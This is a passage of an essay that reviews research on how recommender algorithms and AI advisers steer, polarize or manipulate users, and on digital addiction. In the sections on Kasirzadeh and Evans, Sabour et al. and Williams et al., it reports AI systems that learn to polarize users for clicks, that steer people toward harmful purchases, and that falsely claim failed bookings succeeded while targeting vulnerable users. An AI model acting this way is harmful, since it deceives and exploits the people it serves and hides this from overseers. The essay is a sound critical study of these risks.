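Burr and colleagues classify influences by the part of this calculation they act on. Coercion acts on A, the available actions. A mild example they give is an unskippable promotional video, which removes the option of going straight to the content. Wertheimer's test would usually not count this as coercion, so the word has a weaker meaning here than in the philosophical debate. Deception misleads the user about what the options are worth without changing them. If a title advertises a shocking ending, Marta may value the next video at 10 when it is worth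 −2, and then reason soundly from that false premise.

Few people do such calculations while watching videos. They rely on shortcuts, such as accepting the default, and nudging works through these shortcuts. When the next video starts automatically, Marta can still stop and has not been told anything false, but stopping now takes effort. Burr and colleagues also describe trading, an innocent kind of influence in which the program offers something that benefits both sides, such as a relevant video in return for a click.

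Other effects build up slowly. Repeated rewards may raise the utility a person attaches to watching, which is how Burr and colleagues describe behavioural addiction. Repeatedly watching one kind of video may instead change the probabilities a person assigns to events. After a month of watching car-park quarrels, Marta may believe that they are common all over town. Both effects can reinforce themselves, because her clicks train the program, which selects what she sees next.

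This scheme separates the mechanisms, but behavioural records rarely show which one changed a person's behaviour. If Marta clicks on more quarrels in June than in May, she may enjoy them more, expect more of them, or have got used to tapping the top item. The formula also handles compulsion awkwardly. It describes someone who watches more because she now values watching more, which makes her Frankfurt's willing addict. Modelling the unwilling addict requires two sets of preferences in the same person.

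### Ten rounds with two clips

An invented example shows how a program can gain from the slow effects. In each of ten rounds, a program shows Marta either a useful clip or a gripping one, and earns a point if she clicks. She clicks on a useful clip with probability 0.5, however many she has seen. For gripping clips, the probability starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 each time she is shown one, up to 0.9.

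Ten useful clips earn 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 expected clicks. Ten gripping clips earn 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + (5 × 0.9) = 7.5. A program that maximizes only the next expected click compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows the useful clip. This does not change Marta, so the program makes the same choice in every round and ends with 5.0. A program that maximizes expected clicks over all ten rounds shows the gripping clips, which earn slightly less at first but make Marta click more later. Planning over four rounds is enough to favor the gripping clips, which earn 2.2 expected clicks compared with 2.0 for the useful ones. Over three rounds, the two plans tie at 1.5.

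Suppose that each click on a useful clip is worth +1 to Marta and each click on a gripping clip is worth −0.2, because she mildly regrets it. The useful clips give her +5.0, and the gripping clips give her 7.5 × (−0.2) = −1.5. By changing her, the program gains 2.5 clicks, while she loses 6.5 units of value, a loss that the program's reward does not include.

Limiting a program to planning one step ahead is an unreliable remedy. Recommenders sometimes show items partly to collect data about them. If the program shows the gripping clip twice for this reason, the clip's probability rises to 0.6, and the short-sighted program will then choose it in every remaining round. If the probability had been 0.6 from the start, the program would have shown gripping clips in every round, and planning further ahead would have brought no benefit.

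The example depends entirely on the assumption that each showing adds 0.1. If gripping clips bored people, so that each showing subtracted 0.1, planning ahead would favour the useful clip even more strongly. Researchers have to measure which effect a given kind of video has.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Marta keeps clicking on something worth −0.2 to her. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain this by dividing the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. The reflective self looks ahead, and its preferences count as what the person really wants. They compare the user to a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips but may hope the host will not refill it.

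In the model, a person goes through a stream of items one at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the person moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self gets an average value of v̄ from each item while it remains interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Each item also takes up time that the person could have spent on something else worth W.

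A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, the reflective self would like to leave, but the person stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps responding, which is another p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring no value and still cost W each. Adding the phases together gives:

Expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

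Expected value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second total is negative, the reflective self does not open the app. The table uses invented values (v̄ = 1.6, W = 1 and q = 0.8) to show what happens as content becomes more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Expected items per visit | Expected value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4/5 | No visit | 0 |

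A company that watched only the middle column would see steady improvement up to eight items, and then the user would suddenly leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result that when only moreishness changes, the content that produces the longest visits leaves the user with a value of exactly zero. They suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users abruptly delete their accounts.

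Longer visits can also be better for the user. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.875 because the videos hold the reflective self's interest for longer, visits again grow to eight items, but their value rises from 3 to 4.8. The company can't distinguish the two cases by visit length.

The two changes often come together, since a video that grabs people may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v̄ rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 added to p. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, when a visit lasts six items and is worth 4. Visits are longest at p ≈ 0.87, when they last more than eleven items and are worth nothing. So moderate moreishness can benefit the user, and a company that keeps increasing engagement will help her up to a point and then harm her. Features such as autoplay can also help or harm the user, depending on the content.

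In this model, the company sincerely wants to make users happy and goes wrong only because it treats long visits as a sign of happiness. The argument is therefore stronger than a complaint about advertising revenue, since a charity running the same feed on the same data would make the same mistake. The company can avoid this mistake by collecting other evidence, for example by asking people about their visits.

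The result relies on strong assumptions. One is that the reflective self is always right about what matters, which rules out a person whose reflective self undervalues enjoyment. Another is that the reflective self can accurately predict what a visit will be worth. This protects the user, who would stop visiting if visits did more harm than good, so the worst a company can do is reduce their value to zero. Someone who wrongly believes every evening that she will watch only one video lacks this protection and could keep being made worse off for years.

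The user also doesn't change in this model. Her p, q and v̄ vary only because the company chooses different content, so the company profits from a weakness she already has. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past consumption changes what a person gets from later consumption.

### A program that learns to polarize

Other researchers have simulated users who do change. Their programs use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) ask when such a program would learn to alter a person's opinions to gain later clicks, a behavior they call user tampering.

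Kasirzadeh and Evans draw a causal diagram to check for such an incentive. They call user tampering "learnable" if the program can earn more clicks later by influencing the user's opinions, which it cannot observe. They say the program has learned to do this, or "exploits" tampering, if in some situation it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on opinions. This test is clear, but it requires a simulator because nobody can stop news from influencing real readers.

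In their simulation, a program recommends 30 articles to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. The "strong left" user, one of five invented users, starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the other sources. Users change in one way, loosely based on research into social media. An article from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75.

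The program learned a three-stage strategy. During roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it recommended centrist and left-wing articles, and the user's responses revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half it turned to left-wing articles, which the user now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. For centrists, whom the rule does not affect, it mostly recommended centrist articles. The program also used the strategy with kinds of users that were not part of its training.

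The calculation is the same as for the gripping clips. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks, because she clicks on right-wing articles with probability 0.1 and left-wing ones with probability 0.4. Suppose that seeing it raises her probability of clicking on left-wing articles to 0.44. Each later left-wing article then gains an extra 0.04 expected clicks, so eight of them more than make up for the loss. Showing the right-wing article therefore increases total expected clicks if 20 recommendations remain, but not if only five do.

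A crude program that recommended at random for the first ten rounds, and then stuck with the source that had done best, earned similar rewards, so designers could give up the polarizing strategy without losing much. More worryingly, the learning program arrived at that strategy consistently when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it, so a small advantage was apparently enough. The comparison is slightly flawed, though, because random recommendations also polarize partisans somewhat, since about a third of them come from the opposing side.

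The result depends entirely on the polarization rule, which the researchers wrote into the simulated users and the program then discovered. If real readers were unaffected by opposing articles, the same strategy would only lose clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation shows that a program can exploit tampering, but much less about how this would look on a real service.

As a remedy, they also consider rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks. The program would then gain nothing by changing the user. But people also change on their own. A student who becomes interested in politics after moving to the capital would keep getting the feed that suited her before.

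### Penalties, and the choice of which preferences count

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to allow for such natural change. They propose that a company use records of past behaviour to train a model of how people's preferences develop before it releases a new recommender. The company could then simulate how preferences would shift under the new system and compare those shifts with ones it considers safe.

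They suggest two standards of safety. One is no change at all, so that the user's initial preferences serve as the yardstick. The other is the change that would occur if the user saw randomly chosen items, which Carroll and colleagues call "natural preference shifts". The recommender's objective then has three parts:

Score = value by current preferences + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by natural preferences

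All three parts concern the items that the user picks. The first is ordinary engagement. The second is how much she would have valued those items at the start, and the third is how much she would have valued them if she had spent the same time with a random feed. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the second and third parts count. In the experiments, all three parts had equal weight.

The next table gives the results for simulated users. "Short-sighted" systems maximize the score one step at a time, and "planning" systems maximize it over the long run.

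| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the planning system got the most engagement by drawing users towards one small region of possible tastes. Their eventual choices had slightly negative value when measured by their initial preferences. The short-sighted system pulled users in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the planning system kept users much closer to both standards.

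Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. That is fair in comparison with the short-sighted system, since 5.28 is about 8 per cent below 5.71. But the loss is about 30 per cent in comparison with the unpenalized planning system, which most companies would probably consider significant.

In practice a company would not know its users' real preferences and would have to rely on the trained model. When Carroll and colleagues tested this, the model ranked the penalized and unpenalized planning systems in the right order but scored the unpenalized one too high. When they used the model both to train and to score the unpenalized system, it estimated the system's sum at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. A company could use such a model to choose between two designs, but it would be unwise to treat the score as proof that a design is safe.

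The simulation's design also favours the result. All users start with similar tastes, and the researchers made people with certain other tastes more predictable, so that a system could gain by shifting users towards those tastes. They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not all real settings are like this. The method also assumes that the company knows how preferences turn into choices. If Marta picks the top item out of laziness, a model that doesn't account for laziness will treat her choice as a preference.

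The hardest problem is deciding whether to judge the program by Marta's original values or her new ones, which neither perfect measurements nor mathematics can settle. By the values she started with, the ten gripping clips were worth −1.5. But suppose that by the end she has come to love them and values each click at +1. The same 7.5 clicks are then worth +7.5, more than the useful clips. The program would look harmful in a satisfaction survey on the first day and beneficial in one on the last.

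Initial preferences are a poor standard in many cases. Judging by them would count against the recommendations that helped Ellie House understand her own sexuality, and against any that led a teenager from pop music to jazz. Initial preferences may also have been shaped by earlier recommendations. The random feed is a better standard in one respect, because it allows preferences to change, but it doesn't resemble life without a recommender. People would then see what friends, teachers, editors and advertisers put in front of them. Carroll and colleagues describe the random feed as a rough substitute for something unobtainable, the way a person's tastes would develop if she could take in all the available content herself.

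They defend the penalty as a form of caution, because nobody has to define good change so long as the system stays close to changes that seem reasonably harmless. But the penalty will also discourage some harmless or welcome changes. On Christman's account, autonomy depends on whether the person would accept how a change came about, not how large it is. Since the penalty measures distance rather than acceptance, it seems more useful as a warning that somebody should look into a system than as a measure of lost autonomy.

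### Users who learn from likes

In all these models the program does the learning. People also learn from rewards, and two large studies have fitted equations that describe this learning to records of real behaviour.

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) adapted a theory of how fast laboratory animals press a lever for food. Posting a picture takes the place of pressing the lever, and likes take the place of food. In their model, a person decides how long to wait before posting again by weighing the extra effort of posting in quick succession against the likes missed by waiting. The more likes a person has been getting on average, the more they miss by waiting.

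Suppose the effort of posting is 16 units divided by the hours waited, and each hour of waiting loses one unit in missed likes. The total of the two is lowest at four hours, when each is 4 units. If likes become four times as plentiful, each hour of waiting loses four units, and the best wait falls to two hours. People do not know these figures in advance, so in the model they adjust their timing after each post, according to whether they got more or fewer likes than they had come to expect.

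Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about fashion and gardening. For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. When a user's estimated average reward was high, the gap before the next Instagram post was about 18 per cent (roughly eight hours) shorter. On the forums, the gaps were 8 to 18 per cent shorter.

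Such records cannot rule out other explanations. A holiday, for instance, might lead to both better pictures and more frequent posting. So the researchers also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted humorous pictures on an imitation social network for 25 minutes. Each post received between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. This is good evidence that likes speed up posting, although the experiment tested this only in a short session among strangers.

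The popular comparison with slot machines is about variable reward, the idea that people keep checking because they cannot predict when something good will appear. Burr and colleagues apply it to pulling down a feed to refresh it, while conceding that the evidence on addiction was insufficient. Lindström's experiment is not evidence for this idea because it changed the average number of likes but not their unpredictability, since likes varied over a range of ten in both halves. A test of the idea would have to keep the average the same and compare steady rewards with erratic ones.

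The model also has no term for whether people wish they posted less. An amateur gardener who shares more pictures because others admire her roses is learning from reward, and there is nothing wrong with that. Lindström and colleagues say their data do not directly show whether intense use is addictive or harmful.

*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) adds a second mechanism to reward learning: habit, which here means repeating one's recent average rate of posting regardless of likes. Each person has a "habit weight" that determines how much each mechanism contributes. The researchers compared seven models on the records of 2,696 Twitter users, first exploring one part of the data and then checking the results on the rest under a plan registered in advance. The models that combined both mechanisms fitted best, and also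 outperformed the model by Lindström and colleagues.

People who posted more often had higher habit weights, which fits the idea that frequent use becomes automatic. But posting frequency accounted for only about 1 per cent of the differences in habit weight between people. Older users and men were slightly more habitual, and younger users and women responded slightly more to likes. None of the model's measures of habit and reward learning was linked to wellbeing, as measured by a happiness questionnaire, although Turner and colleagues had expected a link.

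Habit in this sense is very different from compulsion. A journalist who posts her newspaper's headlines at eight every morning, whatever the response, would have a high habit weight but might be content with the habit. To identify compulsive use, researchers would also need to know whether people had tried to stop. Both studies model posting, so they are of little use for understanding someone like Marta, who watches for hours and never posts.

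### Short videos and the economics of addiction

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, do model watching. In the economic theory they use, consumption leaves behind a stock that affects how much a person gets out of consuming more:

Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Sₜ + Cₜ

Cₜ is consumption in period t, Sₜ is the stock built up from earlier periods, and δ is the share of the stock that fades each period. If half the stock fades every day, someone who smokes ten cigarettes a day has a stock that levels off at 20. In the theory, the smoker is a rational planner who takes all this into account.

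For short videos, Xu and colleagues use the following equation:

Preference = aC − ½bC² + wCT + ε

C is the time spent on the current video, on a logarithmic scale, and T is the stock from earlier videos in the same session. The parameter a is the initial benefit of watching, b is how quickly that benefit wears off, and ε is random variation. If w is positive, having watched more already makes further watching more rewarding, which Xu and colleagues call addiction.

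They found a positive w in two sets of records from short-video services, one covering 10,000 volunteers and about a million views. On average, the estimated benefit of watching rose for 6.7 minutes in one set and 4.9 in the other, then fell as people tired. Shopping data showed almost no such pattern. People who watched a moderate number of videos had the highest w. The most frequent watchers had a lower w, but their estimated benefit rose for longer.

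"Addiction" is far too strong a word for these results. A clinician would not recognize addiction, or even compulsive use, in someone who enjoys videos more and more for seven minutes and then gets tired of them. A good novel also becomes more rewarding the further one has read. The theory assumes that an addict is a rational planner with a single set of preferences, so the model cannot represent a person who keeps watching even though, on reflection, she would rather not.

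The measurements also have problems. Xu and colleagues estimate preference by adding the predicted probability of a click to the proportion of the video that the person watched. This infers enjoyment from viewing, an assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues warn against. Viewing time also appears on both sides of the equation, so part of the relationship between the two sides is automatic. With the setting used in the study, each successive term in the sum counts only a tenth as much as the one before, so the stock T mostly reflects a single video, which is weak support for a comparison with substance abuse.

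Xu and colleagues then trained a language model to imitate individual viewers and used it to test a remedy. They reordered the videos in recorded sessions to give less popular categories more exposure. In the simulation, the peak came after about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7, and w became negative. They conclude that more varied feeds can reduce addictive behaviour.

That may be right, but no real person watched the reordered feeds. The addiction equation supplied the reward for training the simulated viewers and also measured the result, so an error in it would affect both steps. A feed can hold people for less time because it has freed them from a compulsion or because it is dull, and the simulation does not distinguish the two. Xu and colleagues add that a company could use the simulator for growth, by finding the point at which users tire and scheduling videos to keep them coming back without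 reaching it.

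## Laboratory experiments on steering people's choices

Simulated viewers follow their designers' equations, and real people may be harder to steer. In a laboratory experiment, researchers steer some people, leave others alone and compare the results. If they assign people to the two groups at random, a large difference between the groups is good evidence that the steering caused it.

### A program that practised on imitation people

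Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a program, called the adversary, to steer people's choices in simple games. A program that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than volunteers can give it, so the adversary practised on a simulation of human players. To build the simulation, the researchers recorded people playing each game without steering, then trained a small neural network to predict a player's next move from the moves and rewards so far. The adversary played against this network repeatedly, earning points when the network behaved as the researchers wanted. The researchers then tested the adversary on new human players. In two of the three games, the network also ran during these tests, using the player's real moves to update a summary of the game so far, which the adversary used to choose its next step.

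In the first game, a player chooses between a left and a right square 100 times. Each choice brings a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary tries to make the player prefer one square, the target, by deciding before each choice which squares will pay. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so a player has no reason to prefer either and might be expected to pick the target half the time. The 157 players, recruited on an online marketplace for small paid tasks, picked it 70 per cent of the time.

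The adversary achieved this by timing the rewards. In simulations, it rewarded the player for choosing the target several times in a row until the player settled there, and after that occasional rewards were enough to keep the player there. It placed the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so that the player would miss them. Some simulated players went straight back to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing, so the adversary put a reward on the other square in the next round.

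Anyone who counted the rewards would conclude that the program treated both squares equally. The players were also sensible to prefer a square that had given rewards. The program misled them by controlling which evidence they saw, and a rule about total rewards did not prevent that.

The human records made the adversary much more effective. An adversary trained against the imitation of people got that imitation to choose the target 76 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for an adversary trained against a standard textbook learning rule. *Attractor Inversion*, a later analysis with smaller networks that are easier to interpret, traces the steering mainly to how people respond when a choice earns nothing. One version of the paper finds that only these responses shift significantly in the game with the squares, while another describes the whole pattern of decisions as changing.

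The second game tests self-control. A player sees 350 shapes and must press the space bar for the common kind, which makes up 90 per cent of them, but not for the rare kind. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared and had no information about the individual player. It spread them out but put more of them near the end, when people had made more mistakes. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order.

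In the third game, a player receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can invest any part of them. The experimenter triples the investment and passes it to the program, which decides how much to return. If the player invests 10 units, the program gets 30. If it returns a quarter, the player ends the round with 17.5 units and the program with 22.5. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversarial program to earn as much as possible and another to make the two totals equal. The first, which 209 people faced, returned a lot early on, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a program that repaid at random. The second, which 155 people faced, left a significantly smaller gap between the two totals than either the first or the random program. It also made some generous early repayments to build trust, so a player might have had trouble telling the two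 trained programs apart at first.

The comparison groups are the main weakness. The people who saw random shapes or random repayments took part first, to supply training data, and the steered players took part later. Differences between the two sets of recruits could therefore explain part of the results. This is a serious concern for the gap of 2.2 errors, but much less so for the finding that players chose one of two equally rewarded squares 70 per cent of the time.

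### Advisers with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied decisions closer to everyday life than choosing the left square. They gave 233 people an AI adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. Each person considered three imaginary situations, which were either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, or personal troubles, such as a quarrel with a friend.

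Each situation had four options. The researchers designed one to be the best and the other three to be harmful. In the purchasing situations, the harmful options were a product that showed signs of being a scam, one that exceeded the budget, and a cheap one with a subscription that would exceed the budget over time. People rated the options from 1 to 10, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The researchers treated the highest-rated option as the person's choice.

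The experiment randomly assigned each person one of three advisers. The first was instructed to be neutral and helpful. The second was told it would earn 100 points for steering the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the best one. The third had the same hidden goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt-tripping and false urgency. All three had the person's personality test scores. The percentages below are shares of decisions.

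| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases:** people | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Preferred a harmful option at the end | 52% | 85% | 84% |
| **Personal troubles:** people | 39 | 37 | 41 |
| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
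| Preferred a harmful option at the end | 34% | 63% | 60% |

Sabour and colleagues emphasize switches to harmful options, but these include switches from one harmful option to another. It is easier to interpret the share of decisions that ended on a harmful option, which also counts people who had preferred the same harmful option all along. The hidden goal raised this share by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of situation. The paper's main tests treat each person's three decisions as if they came from three different people, which overstates the certainty. The effect is just as clear in a further analysis that corrects for this.

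The list of tactics made no detectable difference to people's choices. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm. That is right if it means that the model doesn't need to be taught tactics, but the experiment does not show that the secrecy mattered. Testing that would have required a fourth adviser that disclosed it earned a commission on the expensive tracker. If that adviser had swayed just as many people, the problem would be bad advice rather than hidden influence.

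The evidence about who is most susceptible, such as the paper's link between harmful purchases and low self-esteem, is thin. The researchers tested 27 personal and situational factors in each of the two kinds of situation, and only two of the 54 results reached the usual threshold for significance, when chance alone would produce two or three.

When asked for their impressions, 29 per cent of the people who discussed purchases with the tactical adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 13 per cent of those whose adviser had only the hidden goal. Nobody asked them directly about motives, so more may have been suspicious. Even so, between 76 and 87 per cent of the people in the manipulated groups said their adviser had been helpful, so a company that relied on customer ratings would have seen little wrong.

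### Training on approval

Companies can also train chatbots on such ratings. Sabour's advisers were instructed to steer people, but the chatbot in Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, learned to manipulate users without such instructions, because doing so earned approval. The paper appears to be the first to show that a language model trained on user approval can learn to pick out susceptible users, although all the users were simulated.

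Williams and colleagues started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to users played by other language models, which in effect gave each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They then trained the model to favour the kinds of reply that had received approval over those that had not, and repeated the cycle. Most of the harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles.

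The chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted support for taking drugs or stealing. When a flight-booking tool failed and users could not see the failure, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful step when users were unsure about taking it, and to agree with extreme political opinions.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. In the therapy-like conversations, Williams and colleagues then made 98 per cent of users independent people who disliked being encouraged in bad habits, and 2 per cent gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Encouraging everybody would please only the second group, and giving everybody sound advice would please only the first, so the chatbot had to tell them apart to please both. It learned to do so from users' descriptions of themselves,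 and it encouraged harmful behaviour only in the vulnerable users, even when the descriptions did not say outright that they were gullible.

The conversations were only one or two exchanges long. This chatbot exploited weaknesses its users already had, so it did not need to plan ahead, unlike the polarizing news recommender simulated by Kasirzadeh and Evans, which had to give up clicks early to gain more later.

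Attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot learned to manipulate people more subtly. Instead of lying about bookings, it discouraged people from making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change, and when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

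Williams and colleagues argue that only a small minority of real users needs to resemble the simulated ones. This is a reasonable reply, but a real service would have to detect that minority from sparse and erratic ratings. Some of the simulated behaviour is also hard to believe. For example, users who took the harmful step always had a good experience afterwards, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. For support, they cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on feedback from human evaluators led models to mislead those evaluators about the answers to factual and coding questions. This confirms that approval from real people can reward deception, but it doesn't show that a model would learn to single out vulnerable people.

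### Signing up for an unwanted service

A company can steer people's choices just by how it arranges buttons, without any learning system. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested this by offering people in an online survey a plan to protect them against identity theft. The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild version marked the accept button as recommended and put the choice to decline under "other options". The aggressive version also made people who declined sit through screens about the dangers of identity theft before they could finish. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed that their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged anyone and told everyone the truth at the end.

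In the control group, 11 per cent accepted the plan, compared with 26 per cent in the mild group and 42 per cent in the aggressive group. Since the offer was the same, about 31 of every 100 people in the aggressive group accepted because of the design. The experiment does not show which people these were, because about 11 of the 42 who accepted would have done so anyway.

Some people quit the survey rather than go through all the screens. Slides published by California's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2022), also give sign-up rates that count these people as having declined, which are 11, 25 and 37 per cent. The drop from 42 to 37 per cent implies that roughly one person in eight quit the aggressive version. Hardly anyone quit the mild one. Mild designs may therefore be more useful to a company, since they more than double sign-ups without making many people quit.

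The people who walked out protected themselves, but 37 per cent signed up, compared with 11 per cent when asked plainly, which suggests that many others did not. *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, by Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, describes an objection from sceptics of regulation, who argue that motivated consumers can and will protect themselves. Those who failed to do so here may not have cared much, because declining took effort and the bill seemed far off. Whether the design harmed them depends on whether they would have minded paying.

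Later experiments also show that such designs significantly change behaviour, but the size of the effect varies widely, according to *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns* (Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty, 2026). Some of this variation probably comes from how much a person still has to do after the first click. *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that consumers are more vulnerable to sellers who have stored their payment details, because a single click then completes the purchase. Accepting also took only a click in the identity-theft experiment, and fewer people might have accepted if they had needed to get up and find a bank card.

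Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) ran an experiment outside the laboratory, using a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie-consent screens people saw during their normal browsing. Hiding the options behind an extra click had the largest effect, and purely visual tricks had smaller ones. But people accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the screen contained no tricks. A high acceptance rate on a real website is therefore poor evidence of manipulation unless it can be compared with the rate on a plain screen.

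### Small stakes and a single session

Laboratory participants have little to lose, and people may give way more easily when nothing depends on their answer. Dezfouli's players could win at most 50 cents from the squares, and nobody in Sabour's study had to wear the tracker or live with the consequences of the quarrel. Sabour's participants also had to keep talking to the adviser, when at home they might have closed the chat after two turns. For both reasons, the experiments may overstate how much such a system could influence an ordinary customer.

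In other respects, these experiments may understate how much an AI adviser can steer people's choices. The adviser that Sabour and colleagues tested had only about eleven turns with each person and the results of a short personality test, while a real service may have years of someone's records and can try repeatedly. The researchers also excluded people who reported physical or mental illness. This was ethically right, but it may have removed some of the people such an adviser would harm most. It is hard to say which errors are larger, so the 30-point effect is not a reliable estimate for any real product.

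We can learn almost nothing about compulsive use from these experiments. Sabour's took people about an hour on average, and participants don't have to struggle to stop, because the session ends. The experiments also don't show whether an effect lasts. Luguri and Strahilevitz sent no bills, so we don't know whether a person who signed up for identity-theft protection by mistake would cancel when the first bill arrived or pay for years without noticing.

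Laboratory researchers can ask participants about their choices, and they could make more use of this advantage. Luguri and Strahilevitz asked participants how free they had felt to refuse, which comes closer to the question of autonomy than counting sign-ups does. Sabour and colleagues ended their study by telling every participant what it was about, which option was best and why the others might be harmful. They could easily have collected a third round of ratings at that point. Anyone who still wanted the expensive tracker would presumably have had their own reasons, so the ratings would have come close to Christman's test of whether people accept a preference once they know how they acquired it.

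## Field experiments on feeds, autoplay and time limits

To find out whether people use an app more than they want to, researchers have to study how they use it on their own phones in daily life. They also need some evidence of what people would choose at a calmer moment, because time spent on the app does not by itself show how much people want to use it.

### A bonus and a time limit

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, looked for this evidence among American adults with Android phones, recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. By "addiction" they mean a habit combined with a self-control problem, which is a weaker claim than clinical addiction. Their main results cover 1,933 people, who took part in the spring and summer of 2020. Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, an app that checked every five seconds what was on the screen. The study concentrated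 on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. At the start, 42 per cent said they used their phones the right amount. Nearly everyone else said they used them too much and wanted, on average, to cut down by about a third.

The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. While the bonus lasted, this group spent 56 minutes a day less on the apps than the others, a drop of 39 per cent. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. This is good evidence of habit, since using the apps less in May made people use them less in July.

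A habit may be welcome, however. Someone who posts less for three weeks also has fewer conversations to return to, and that alone could keep her use down. To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave a random 60 per cent of participants, chosen independently of the bonus, a version of Phone Dashboard with daily time limits. Participants could set a limit for each app, but a new limit took effect only the next day, so they had to choose it in advance. The app closed when the time ran out. A further random draw determined whether a participant could extend the limit immediately, after a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all.

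Participants were not paid to set time limits, but 89 per cent of those with access to the feature set a limit that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had such a limit in the last three weeks of the study. Access to the feature reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks. People have no reason to pay for limits if they expect to stop when they intend to, so this is fairly direct evidence that many participants expected to use the apps more than they wanted to.

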